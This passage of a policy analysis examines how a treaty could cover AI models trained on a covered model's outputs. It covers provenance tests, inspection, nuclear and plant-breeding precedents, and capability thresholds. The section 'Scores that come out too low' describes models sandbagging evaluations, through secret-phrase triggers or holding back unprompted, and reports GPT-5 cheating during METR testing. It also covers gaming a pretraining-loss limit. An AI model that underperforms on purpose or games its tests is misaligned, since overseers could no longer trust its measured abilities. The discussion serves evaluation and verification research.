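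Inspectors who have only API access to a suspected copy have to compare behaviour, and make more mistakes. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent random prompts to a suspect and its possible parent and counted how often both produced the same next token. They flagged the suspect only if it agreed with the parent significantly more often than with any of a set of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models with up to four billion weights, they found 80% to 90% of the fine-tuned descendants, and 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were descendants. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect's behaviour reflects the order of the parent's training examples. Later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, so the order should show in a descendant's behaviour but not in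 an independent model's.

None of this helps with Cedar, because in case C the tests would correctly trace the student to its open-weight base but would not detect that it was also trained on $500 worth of answers from Alder.

### What an accusation is worth

Suppose inspectors test 1,000 models, of which 20 were trained on Alder's answers, with a test that detects 80% of such models and wrongly accuses 5% of the others. It finds 16 of the 20, but it also accuses 49 of the 980 innocent models. Of the 65 accusations, only 16 are right, about a quarter. In general, if *r* is the share of models trained on Alder, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

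share of accusations that are right = *r* · *d* / (*r* · *d* + (1 − *r*) · *f*)

Applying the published rates to the same 1,000 models shows how much the false-alarm rate matters:

| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues, with a teacher new to the test | 68% | 26% | 5% |
| Sander and colleagues, API access, three-token watermark | 1.3% | 0.1% | 21% |
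| Chen and Du, with 50 comparison models per group | 100% | 2% | 51% |
| Chang and colleagues, three-token watermark | 45% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Chang and colleagues, one-token watermark | 79% | 0.1% | 94% |

A positive result from a test that misses more than half of the models trained on another's outputs can therefore be much better evidence than one from a test that catches them all. The rates come from small student models under laboratory conditions, so the table is a rough guide. It omits Rawat and colleagues' better result, no false alarms in 19 cases when the teacher was familiar, because 19 cases are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 15%.

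Testing a model against many covered models raises the chance of a false alarm. If the treaty covers ten models and inspectors run a separate test for each, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, an innocent model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Rawat and colleagues corrected for the number of candidate models, as any official procedure would have to.

Logs help inspectors choose likelier suspects. Suppose inspectors test only developers whose accounts collected a great deal of chemistry from Alder, and half of them trained on it. If the test catches 80% of the models trained on Alder's outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others, 94% of the accusations would be right. A positive result would be much weaker evidence against a model picked at random. The 90% to 95% that Nikolić and colleagues report would also fall if inspectors tested mostly unrelated models.

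### Innocent and mistaken matches

Repeating the test won't remove some causes of false alarms. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), the researchers best placed to measure these causes, studied documents rather than models. For *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, they used an AI agent to read the papers, data descriptions and code behind four unusually open model releases, and then the documents behind everything those releases had used. They verified 1,654 links, of which only 28 ran through weights and 350 ran through operations on training data, such as generating or filtering text. Some chains were eight steps long, and the developers hadn't known about some of the links.

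The main paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, says that OpenAI's models generated its training data. An appendix mentions data from another tool, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. If Claude were a covered model, DR Tulu would fall under paragraph 5, but someone who had read only the main paper would deny it in good faith.

Developers also share sources of data. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was used to create or judge training data 70 times across the releases that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced, and R1 was used 43 times. Two developers who download the same public dataset written by R1 will have models that resemble each other and R1, although neither model was trained on the other's outputs. A test that compares a suspect only with Alder could wrongly identify Alder as the source of a resemblance that comes from shared data. A second test doesn't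 help much if the shared data misleads both.

Web text causes a similar problem. A watermark test could correctly find Alder's mark in the model in case D, even though its developer never meant to collect marked text. The *p*-value concerns whether marked text was in the training data, but applying a treaty that exempts accidental training also requires evidence of how that text got there.

When a student has several teachers, the evidence for each one is weaker. Chang and colleagues could not detect the watermark when it was in a tenth or less of the student's examples, but detected it in more than 90% of students when it was in three quarters. Rawat and colleagues studied only students with a single teacher. They also leave open whether their test would identify the original writer, the rewriter, or neither when one model writes the text and another rewrites it, as often happens when developers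 clean up a dataset.

No statistical test measures how much the teacher's text affected the student. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher of a student trained on only 32 examples, far too few to pass on much ability. A very small *p*-value could therefore come from training on a few answers or from a deliberate campaign to train on the teacher's outputs.

### What an inspector could see

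A rival company can query a suspect model through its API and, if the developer published the weights, examine those too. Treaty inspectors could also ask for the training data, the code and the saved versions of the model, and ask to speak to the people who made it.

If inspectors had Cedar's training data and Alder's watermark key, they could test the chemistry answers in the data, where about 100 tokens are enough, instead of looking for a faint trace in Cedar. If Alder's owner gave them its logs, they could also search for identical passages without showing either company the other's records. A long passage that appears word for word in both the logs and the training data is hard to explain by chance, so inspectors wouldn't have to estimate how many of the 980 innocent models a test would wrongly flag.

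Code and scripts show how the developer used the text. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that the training scripts of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, used Qwen3-32B to judge answers that software could not check. In case E, where Alder only graded the student's attempts, such a script might be the best evidence.

All of this assumes that the developer hands over the real files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, describes how states could check this. The developer declares which data and code produced which weights. Inspectors rerun parts of the training on a small group of chips that both sides trust and compare the results with the declared ones. Sensors such as power meters show whether the declared runs account for all the computing in the data centre, so the developer can't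 hide another run. Other checks use security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

Much of the hardware does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues list recognising data and code designed to pass a partial rerun dishonestly as an open problem. States could set up staff interviews and whistleblower protection sooner. These may be the most useful checks on training data, because somebody bought the two million answers or wrote the program that collected them. But interviews would work only if the staff knew where the data came from, and the developers in Adhikesaven's study sometimes didn't.

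Inspectors would also have to find the part of training that used Alder's answers. At the chip speed used earlier, Cedar's pretraining takes about four months on 2,000 H800 chips, and one pass through Alder's answers takes about two hours. A rerun of a few randomly chosen days would almost certainly miss those two hours. It would take less computing to ask for the weights saved just before and after each late stage of training and give both versions the same chemistry test. If the score jumped, inspectors would know which data to examine. Repeating that stage without Alder's text, as a developer seeking an exemption might, would show how much of the jump came from Alder.

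Baker and colleagues limited their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller developers. Cedar's pretraining would probably qualify. The student in case C is far too small, so its developer would never have to declare anything. Unless someone reported the developer, inspectors would have to rely on Alder's logs and on tests of the finished model, and these methods sometimes give false alarms.

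## How other treaties and laws follow information instead of material

Negotiators in other fields have also had to regulate things made with somebody else's information, and they have found ways to do so without proving each case. A country can build a uranium facility from foreign drawings without importing a machine, so rules on exported machines don't cover it. Rules on collecting plants likewise miss a drug company that copies a plant's gene from a downloaded sequence.

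### Nuclear plants built with transferred know-how

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The next year, the main nuclear exporters began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for sales, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In June 1975, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight reactors and the technology for the whole fuel cycle. The technology included enrichment, which raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce material for power stations or bombs, and Brazil had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

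The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect whatever Germany shipped. But Brazilian engineers who had learned to run a German plant might build a second one themselves. The three parties dealt with this in a safeguards agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Texte de l'Accord de garanties du 26 février 1976* (1976). Brazil and Germany promised not to use certain things for weapons or any other military purpose:

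- material and plants that one country transferred to the other
- plants that either country designed, built or operated using technical information from the other
- nuclear material that came out of any of these, including later generations of fissile material

Plutonium from a Brazilian plant built to German drawings would therefore be covered, and so would plutonium later bred from it. The sending government had to have designated the information as relevant, and publicly available information didn't count.

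When Germany first transferred know-how in a sensitive field such as enrichment, it had to describe the process to the IAEA. For the next 20 years, the agreement presumed that any Brazilian plant using the same, or essentially the same, physical or chemical process was built or run with German information. The presumption was meant to avoid arguments about which drawings an engineer had used. Brazil had to report the plants it covered. If Germany thought Brazil had left one out, it had to raise the matter promptly, and the two countries had to tell the IAEA at once if they disagreed.

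Fifteen exporting governments adopted a similar rule in the Suppliers Group's guidelines, which the IAEA published as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). An exporter of enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water technology was to make the buyer accept inspections at every plant "of the same type", as defined by a list. After a transfer of centrifuge technology, for example, any other centrifuge enrichment plant in the buyer's country was of the same type. The guidelines set up a "conclusive presumption" that such a plant used the transferred technology, so a buyer could not avoid inspections by showing that its engineers had worked everything out from textbooks.

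The 20-year periods also started at different times. Suppose a supplier described its centrifuges to the IAEA in 1980 and the first plant started up in 1990. The presumption would end in 2000 under the German-Brazilian agreement, but under the guidelines it would cover new plants until at least 2010. A plant that came under inspection during the period stayed under inspection afterwards, and the supplier could still try to show that a later plant used its technology.

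A presumption this broad will sometimes be wrong, but the consequences of a mistake were modest. A country that really had invented its own plant had to admit inspectors and keep accounts of its uranium, but it didn't have to close the plant or pay damages. A treaty on AI models could tolerate similar mistakes if it only required suspected student models to be tested, but not if it banned them.

### Brazil's other route to enrichment

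The presumption covered only the process Germany transferred. Brazil wanted gas centrifuges, but Britain and the Netherlands, which shared the technology with Germany, vetoed the sale, according to Bandarra's *From Bonn with love* (2020). Brazil got the jet nozzle instead, an experimental method that pushes uranium gas through a tight curve to separate the heavier atoms. Forty-five years later, nobody had shown that it could work commercially.

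Germany also declined to transfer the technology for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. Brazil's military government responded with a secret programme, separate from the German cooperation and without safeguards, as Patti describes in *Origins and Evolution of the Brazilian Nuclear Program (1947-2011)*. Through this programme, Brazil mastered both the production of the gas and enrichment by centrifuge in the early 1980s, but the government did not announce this until 1987.

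The presumption didn't apply to the navy's centrifuges, because they use a different process from the jet nozzle. Inspectors would have had to prove that German information had gone into them, and people still dispute whether it did. The former inspector David Albright alleged that Germans helped develop an earlier Brazilian centrifuge, which Brazil denied, according to Daphne Morrison's brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Technicians trained in Germany worked at the institute concerned, and one researcher wrote that Brazil had secretly imported a special West German lathe. Even proof of such help might not have been enough, because the agreement covered information that the German government had designated, and the government would not have designated information transferred in secret.

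Bandarra writes that President Jimmy Carter and his national security adviser had worried about a different loophole. They thought the 1976 safeguards could not stop Brazil from copying German plants unless the copies also came under inspection. The agreement did put copies under inspection, at least if Brazil reported them. Its real weakness was that Brazil could pursue a technology Germany had never supplied.

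Some governments had wanted a broader rule from the start. The United States had put a clause in its agreements with Egypt and Israel requiring safeguards on all nuclear facilities in those countries, as Patti and Spektor note in *Henry Kissinger's Failed Attempt to Accommodate Nuclear Brazil* (2020). When the guidelines came out in 1978, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland called for the same condition on exports generally. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said they did not yet have the laws to fully apply even the agreed rules on technology.

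In 1992 the Suppliers Group adopted the broader rule, agreeing to export sensitive items only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and it added the rule to its main guidelines in 1995, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992), published in July 1992, still included the 20-year presumption. The main text in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) no longer includes the rule on plants of the same type. That text requires safeguards on all nuclear material in the buyer's peaceful activities, and asks exporters of enrichment plants to supply them in a way that does not let the buyer replicate them.

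Once every nuclear plant in a country is open to inspection, it hardly matters whose drawings its engineers used. Brazil also accepted IAEA safeguards on its nuclear activities, in a 1991 agreement with Argentina and the IAEA. A protocol of October 1998 suspended safeguards under the German agreement, according to the entry for the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976*.

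### A presumption for student models

The nuclear presumption needed a recorded transfer and a similar result. Drafters could ask for the same two things in a treaty on AI:

> Inspectors shall presume that a developer trained a model on a covered model's answers if the developer obtained more than 1,000 of those answers on a listed subject in the previous three years and the new model scores within ten points of the covered model on that subject.

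Under this rule, Alder's logs and a chemistry test would be enough to show that Cedar is covered, without a watermark or a statistical test that can raise false alarms. The model in case C would also be covered if it scored well enough on the chemistry test, since its developer bought 10,000 answers. The email sorter would not be covered, because it can't answer chemistry questions.

Suppose a chemical company used Alder's answers to check a database, then trained a model on its own laboratory records. A conclusive presumption would cover the company by mistake, and the company could not rebut it. A fairer rule would let the company open its training data to inspectors, who could search it for Alder's text.

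The comparison with nuclear plants is weakest on the recorded transfer. Germany knew what it was sending and had to report it, but a developer who uses fraudulent accounts or buys answers from a broker may never appear by name in Alder's logs. Alder is also the developer's competitor, so inspectors would need to check its logs before relying on them.

The process used to make language models doesn't help decide which ones are similar, because most have the same basic design and learn by the same update rule. A rule about models "of the same type" would therefore cover nearly all of them. The rule above uses test scores instead, so it needs a reliable test of ability even though it is a rule about ancestry.

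A uranium plant also takes years to build and is hard to hide, whereas the training run in case C takes nine hours. A twenty-year presumption would be far too long for commercial purposes, but stored answers about dangerous chemistry would still be usable after three years. As Brazil did, a developer could avoid the presumption, in this case by having its model learn chemistry from an unlisted open-weight model.

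### Plant varieties that keep most of their parent

Plant breeders have rights over the varieties they develop, but they also depend on one another's work. The main treaty on these rights is the UPOV Convention, named for the French acronym of the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants. It lets anyone breed a new variety from a protected one and normally sell the result without permission.

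This freedom made it easy to profit from tiny changes. A company could insert one gene into a rival's successful maize, or find a mutant of a rival's rose with a slightly different colour, and register it as a new variety. The 1991 version of the convention therefore extended the first breeder's rights to varieties "essentially derived" from the protected one. Article 14(5) sets three conditions:

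- The new variety comes predominantly from the initial variety, or from another variety that does.
- It is clearly distinguishable from the initial variety.
- It keeps the initial variety's essential characteristics, apart from differences that result from the act of derivation.

So neither ancestry nor resemblance alone obliges a breeder to the owner of a protected variety. A breeder may owe nothing for a variety bred from a protected lettuce if it is different enough, or for an almost identical lettuce bred from unrelated plants.

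Repeated backcrossing shows what "predominantly" means. A breeder who wants to move one gene for disease resistance into a good lettuce crosses the two plants, then crosses the offspring with the good lettuce again and again. After *n* of these further crosses, the average share of the good lettuce's genes is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹

The original lettuce contributes 50% of the genome after the first cross, 75% after one backcross and about 99.2% after six. The result is a resistant version of the original, and the original's breeder can demand a licence for it.

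The convention also covers successive generations of derived varieties. If variety B is essentially derived from A, and C from B, A's breeder has rights over both B and C, but B's breeder has none over C. Only the first variety's breeder holds these rights, so the number of claims on a variety doesn't grow with each generation.

### Who has to prove it

The first breeder rarely knows how a rival bred a plant, because the rival holds the breeding records. Breeders therefore compare DNA. A laboratory tests both plants for a set of genetic markers and divides the number they share by the number found in at least one of them. If 98 markers appear in both lettuces and two more appear in only one, the similarity is 98/100, or 0.98.

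For lettuce, the International Seed Federation, the seed companies' trade body, set the similarity threshold at 0.96. Above that, the second breeder has to prove that the variety is not essentially derived, for instance by producing breeding records. High similarity doesn't settle the dispute, since two breeders using the same small stock of parents can honestly get similar plants. Thresholds vary by crop for this reason. For perennial ryegrass, where plants within one variety differ considerably, the federation used 0.60. The convention contains no thresholds, but under UPOV's explanatory notes, evidence of derivation or of shared characteristics may justify reversing the burden of proof.

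Courts have decided few of these cases, and the first breeder has not always won. In 2009 a Dutch appeal court compared two varieties of gypsophila, the small white flower in many bouquets, and decided that *Blancanieves* was not essentially derived from *Million Stars*, largely because the two differed in too many visible characteristics. The second condition protects honest breeders, but it may also let a copier defeat a claim by changing enough visible traits.

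The convention would not cover Cedar if a drafter simply replaced "variety" with "model". A breeder who reproduces a protected rose's colour using other roses has imitated the plant without using its genes, and owes nothing. Cedar's developer similarly imitated Alder without using its weights. Essential derivation better describes Birch, which keeps nearly all of Alder's weights. Even if drafters counted training text as ancestry, the word "predominantly" would exclude Cedar, because Alder's answers made up less than a thousandth of Cedar's training data.

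The requirement of shared characteristics is more useful. If paragraph 5, the broad output-derivation clause, also required the student model to keep a listed dangerous ability, it would exclude the email sorter and still cover Cedar. New York's distillation prong had a vaguer requirement of this kind, and a treaty could improve on it by naming the subject and the test.

Shifting the burden of proof makes even more sense for models than for lettuces, since the developer has the training data and the inspector usually has only the finished model. Setting the threshold would be harder, though. Lettuce breeders can measure how alike unrelated lettuces normally are, but student models often share public training data, so inspectors would have to remeasure normal resemblance every few months and would need access to enough independent models to do it.

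Developers can also disguise their sources more easily than breeders can. A breeder can't change most of a plant's markers without more breeding, but a developer can have another model reword every answer before training.

### Genetic data that anyone can download

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognises each country's authority over its own genetic resources. A foreign company that wants to collect a plant or microbe for research needs the country's consent and must agree with it on how to share the benefits. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, added more detailed rules. But the convention defines genetic material as material "containing functional units of heredity", and a text file listing a gene's letters contains no such units.

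Researchers deposit genetic sequences in public databases, where a company can download one, order synthetic DNA to match and make a product from it without visiting the country of origin. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity call this data "digital sequence information". For years, many countries rich in wildlife argued that the convention's rules on sharing benefits should apply to it, and many countries with large biotechnology industries disagreed.

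Tracing each use would have been very difficult even if they had agreed. A laboratory may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries to design one enzyme, and no single sequence accounts for the result. In December 2022 the parties recognised that tracking and tracing all such data was not practical and decided to create a common fund instead.

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity settled the details of payments for genetic sequence data in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024. Companies should pay if they work in a sector that benefits from the data, such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, or plant and animal breeding, and exceed at least two of three limits, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. A drug company with $300 million in profit and $2 billion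 in revenue would pay $3 million at the first rate or $2 million at the second. Nobody has to show which sequences the company used or where they came from. At least half the money should go towards the needs of Indigenous peoples and local communities.

The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. It was weak because the decision says companies "should" pay, which leaves payment voluntary unless a government requires it by law. The first contribution, in the fund's first year, was reportedly $1,000. The United States, home to many of the largest potential payers, has never ratified the convention.

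A fund like this would suit the commercial side of the distillation dispute. American developers complain that rivals profit from their models without paying, and writers and publishers make a similar complaint about those developers. Large AI companies could pay a fixed share of revenue into a common pool, and no one would have to prove whose text trained which model. This would only work if governments made payment compulsory and could agree on who should receive the money.

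The same approach could also assign safety duties. A treaty could require every AI developer above a certain size to submit its new models for testing, whatever their training data, which would avoid the question of ancestry. It would cover the small model that Alder's owner makes for itself in case F, and the independent model in case H if its developer was large enough. But a company's size is a much better guide to how much it can pay than to how dangerous its models are. A group with no revenue could make a student model as cheap as the one in case C. The Cali Fund is only slightly smaller if a few small companies pay nothing, but if a few small developers skip testing, one of their models could help somebody make a toxic agent.

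## Covering models by what they can do

A capability criterion covers a model based on what it can do, regardless of its ancestry or how small its developer is. Drafters can write the criterion as a list of dangerous abilities, a comparison with the best existing models, or a minimum score on an agreed test.

### Lists, comparisons and scores

Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks that define dangerous abilities, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Anthropic's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets a threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. If a treaty copied that wording, its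 parties would soon argue about what "significantly" means. The same assessment found that Anthropic had set a numerical threshold only for AI research and hadn't explained how it would measure that threshold.

Companies also define their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on consequences, namely extra expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without ever having set a threshold for it.

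Anterola and colleagues propose to translate such wording into a common unit:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 3% adds $10 million. The researchers then multiply this added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, lower for vetted customers, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights, because anyone can copy those and remove the safeguards. If the factor were 0.2 for vetted customers and 3 for open weights, the same model would add $2 million in the first case and $30 million in the second. The method is sensible, but the researchers describe their figures for cyberattacks as illustrative, and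 they found too little evidence to set any for biological weapons. Setting figures for chemical weapons may be no easier.

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, and may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the duties end then. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact equal those of the most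 advanced models.

The Commission could in principle designate Cedar, which falls below 10²⁵ FLOP on the European count. But Cedar matches Alder only in chemistry, so the Commission would probably have to rely on Cedar's impact. A threshold set relative to the best model also stops covering old models as new ones improve. Suppose a treaty covers any model within ten points of the best on some general index, and Alder scores 150 when the best model scores 155. Two years later the best scores 180. The treaty no longer covers Alder or any of its students, though their chemistry capabilities are as dangerous as before. A relative threshold is therefore a poor choice for a fixed hazard, though it suits a law about the newest and least understood models.

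An agreed test score is the simplest capability rule to apply. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how testers can estimate a model's score from whichever benchmarks it has been run on. But a general index can hide how well a model does in one subject, so Alder's treaty would need a chemistry test. The smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1, for example, beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics but did much worse at science.

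Suppose the parties agree on a test, scored as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, and set the threshold at 60. Alder scores 90. Birch, Cedar and the independent model in case H score about the same, so the criterion covers all three. Covering case H is the important change, since no rule about ancestry could do so. Coverage of the students in cases C, E, F and G, and of the model in case D that picked up some of Alder's answers from the web, would depend on each model's own score. The email sorter scores zero and is not covered. Neither is a copy of Alder whose owner has really removed its chemistry ability, although a weight-descent clause would cover that copy permanently. Inspectors could decide all these cases without logs, watermark keys or training data.

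### The argument for testing ability

The case for a capability criterion has three premises:

1. The parties want to control Alder because of what people could do with it.
2. What people can do with a model depends on the model itself, however its developer made it.
3. Testers can measure that well enough, and soon enough, to decide which models cross the line.

If all three hold, the treaty should cover the models that cross the line and leave the rest alone.

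The premise about the parties' motives fits a treaty against misuse better than it fits the MIRI draft, which aims to stop anyone from training a model that doesn't exist yet. The premise about the model itself is hard to dispute. A poisoner is equally dangerous whether the same working recipe comes from Alder, Cedar or the model in case H. Ancestry still matters as evidence, because testers who know that a model learned from Alder have a reason to look harder for hidden chemistry knowledge.

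Most of the disagreement is about measurement. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on evaluations, judged in 2025 that evaluations were not on track to play the role governments and companies expected of them.

### Finding out after training

Scher and colleagues settled for covering models by compute in the MIRI draft because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, but the draft also makes some use of tests. For runs large enough to need approval, the coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the model as it trains and pause the run if the model shows "worrisome" capabilities.

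Such checks work less well on a model trained on another model's outputs. Cedar would look like an ordinary model through months of pretraining and then learn Alder's chemistry skills in about two hours. Inspectors would therefore have to test it after each late stage of training and again before anyone used it.

Covering a model by what it can do once it is finished is early enough for a treaty against misuse, provided that nobody steals the weights first, because a finished Cedar harms no one until somebody asks it for help. But it is too late for a treaty against superintelligence, whose supporters fear what a model might do while only its developer has it.

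### Scores that come out too low

A test shows what the testers managed to get out of a model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for "low elicitation" and "high elicitation", based on how much work testers put into the prompts, tools and software around the model. Even a small effort can matter. Muennighoff and colleagues' student model solved two more contest problems when they just added the word "Wait".

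Distillation makes further training cheap, which matters even more. The open-weight base in case C might score 40 on the chemistry test, and 62 after someone spends $520 on Alder's answers and a few hours of chip time. Drafters would have to decide whether to count those 22 points as part of the base model's ability. Counting them is safer for weights that a developer plans to publish, because nobody can recall published weights, and testers could spend the $520 themselves to measure the gain. But the treaty would then cover many open-weight models that are harmless as released. For a model behind an API, the owner can refuse to sell fine-tuning on toxic agents.

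Question-and-answer tests may also measure the wrong thing. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat simulations in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates estimates how much the model helps. This is much closer to a treaty's concern than a percentage of correct answers, but it requires volunteers, supervision and a comparison group for every model.

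A developer who wanted a low score could train Cedar to give poor chemistry answers unless the question contained a secret phrase. A model might also hold back without being told to. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system that reviewed GPT-5's reasoning caught GPT-5 cheating many times, but helped show that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident of this. METR warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

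Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts that coming models will more often recognise when they are being evaluated, and that the main auditing methods will work less well (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Inspectors could briefly train a copy of the suspect model on chemistry problems to bring out any hidden abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that auditors do something similar and also read the training code and data. Brief training should reveal abilities hidden behind a secret phrase more reliably than asking better questions, though no auditor could be sure of having found everything. Inspectors would also need the weights, or at least an owner who will run the training for them.

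### Three models near one line

Even an honest test of an honest model has a margin of error. If a model would answer a share *p* of all possible questions correctly, its score on a test of *n* questions has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a model scoring near 60% on a 260-question test, the standard error is about 3 points. Real indexes have errors of a similar size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

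Suppose the models in cases G, C and E have true abilities of 68, 62 and 57. With the line at 60, a perfect test would cover only G and C. The table gives the chance that a real test covers each model if inspectors apply the line as written, lower it by 5 points to be cautious, or raise it by 5 points to avoid covering harmless models.

| Model | Real ability | Line at 60 | Line at 55 | Line at 65 |
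|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case G | 68 | 99.6% | Almost 100% | 84% |
| Case C | 62 | 75% | 99% | 16% |
| Case E | 57 | 16% | 75% | 0.4% |

The model in case C escapes coverage a quarter of the time under the plain rule. If its developer may run four different tests on it and submit the lowest score, it escapes 69% of the time. Averaging the four scores instead halves the error and raises the chance of covering the model to 91%.

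Averaging doesn't correct tests that systematically score models too low. If the testers' poor prompts lower every model's score by 5 points, a single test covers the model in case C 16% of the time, and the average of four tests covers it only 2% of the time. Adding questions to a test also makes the wrong result more likely. A treaty's testing budget should therefore go to better elicitation before longer tests.

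When a model's capability is in doubt, a line at 55 risks covering harmless models, while a line at 65 risks leaving out dangerous ones and exposing the public to harm. If a covered model only has to undergo further testing, 55 seems the better choice.

### The dispute over pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI proposed pretraining loss as a measure that rival developers could share. It measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, as the average loss per token before any later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published this loss for successive OpenAI models and argued for using it to compare developers and inform safety standards. Pachocki also proposed "common limits", based on this and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

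A treaty could borrow such a limit on pretraining loss. Testers wouldn't need dangerous questions, and the measure would still work once models got every answer right. However, its faults matter for distillation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4 that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

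Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers also happens after pretraining, so a limit on pretraining loss would treat the student in case C the same as the open-weight base it came from, regardless of its $500 worth of chemistry training.

Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 140 on the same passage, they predict it equally well, but a model that splits it into 200 tokens averages 0.70 per token and one that splits it into 250 averages 0.56. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this. Deliberate manipulation is harder to fix. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss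 on that text is infinite and it complies with any limit on how low loss may be.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could amend. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would add measures of finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Both positions move away from relying on a single number. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the loss misses "at least half the picture" but still wants every developer to publish it.

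### Lines and tests that go out of date

A limit based on pretraining loss can also become obsolete quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.05 below the best model's loss would have lasted more than two years at the old rate but would last less than four months at the new one.

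Compute thresholds have the opposite problem, because developers need fewer operations each year for the same ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls by a factor of three each year. An ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10²² in three years. After just over four years it would take less than 10²², the level below which their draft requires no reports. They would ban some research partly for this reason. They would also let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the American and Chinese governments approved it.

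A threshold set at a fixed hazard should last longer, since a toxic agent is no less toxic when models improve, but the tests become outdated. Any cheap model may now be able to answer questions that only a dangerous model could answer in 2025, in which case a score above 60 no longer means much. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* makes this complaint about companies that justify a release by showing what a model can't do. METR had to add longer tasks to one of its best-known tests in 2026 and remove flawed ones, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Treaty parties could describe the dangerous ability in the treaty and leave the questions to a technical body, which could replace them without reopening negotiations.

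### Models that nobody submits

A capability criterion doesn't help inspectors find a model. If the developer in case C publishes the weights, anyone can test them. Otherwise, inspectors learn about the model only from a whistleblower, from Alder's logs, or after somebody has used it.

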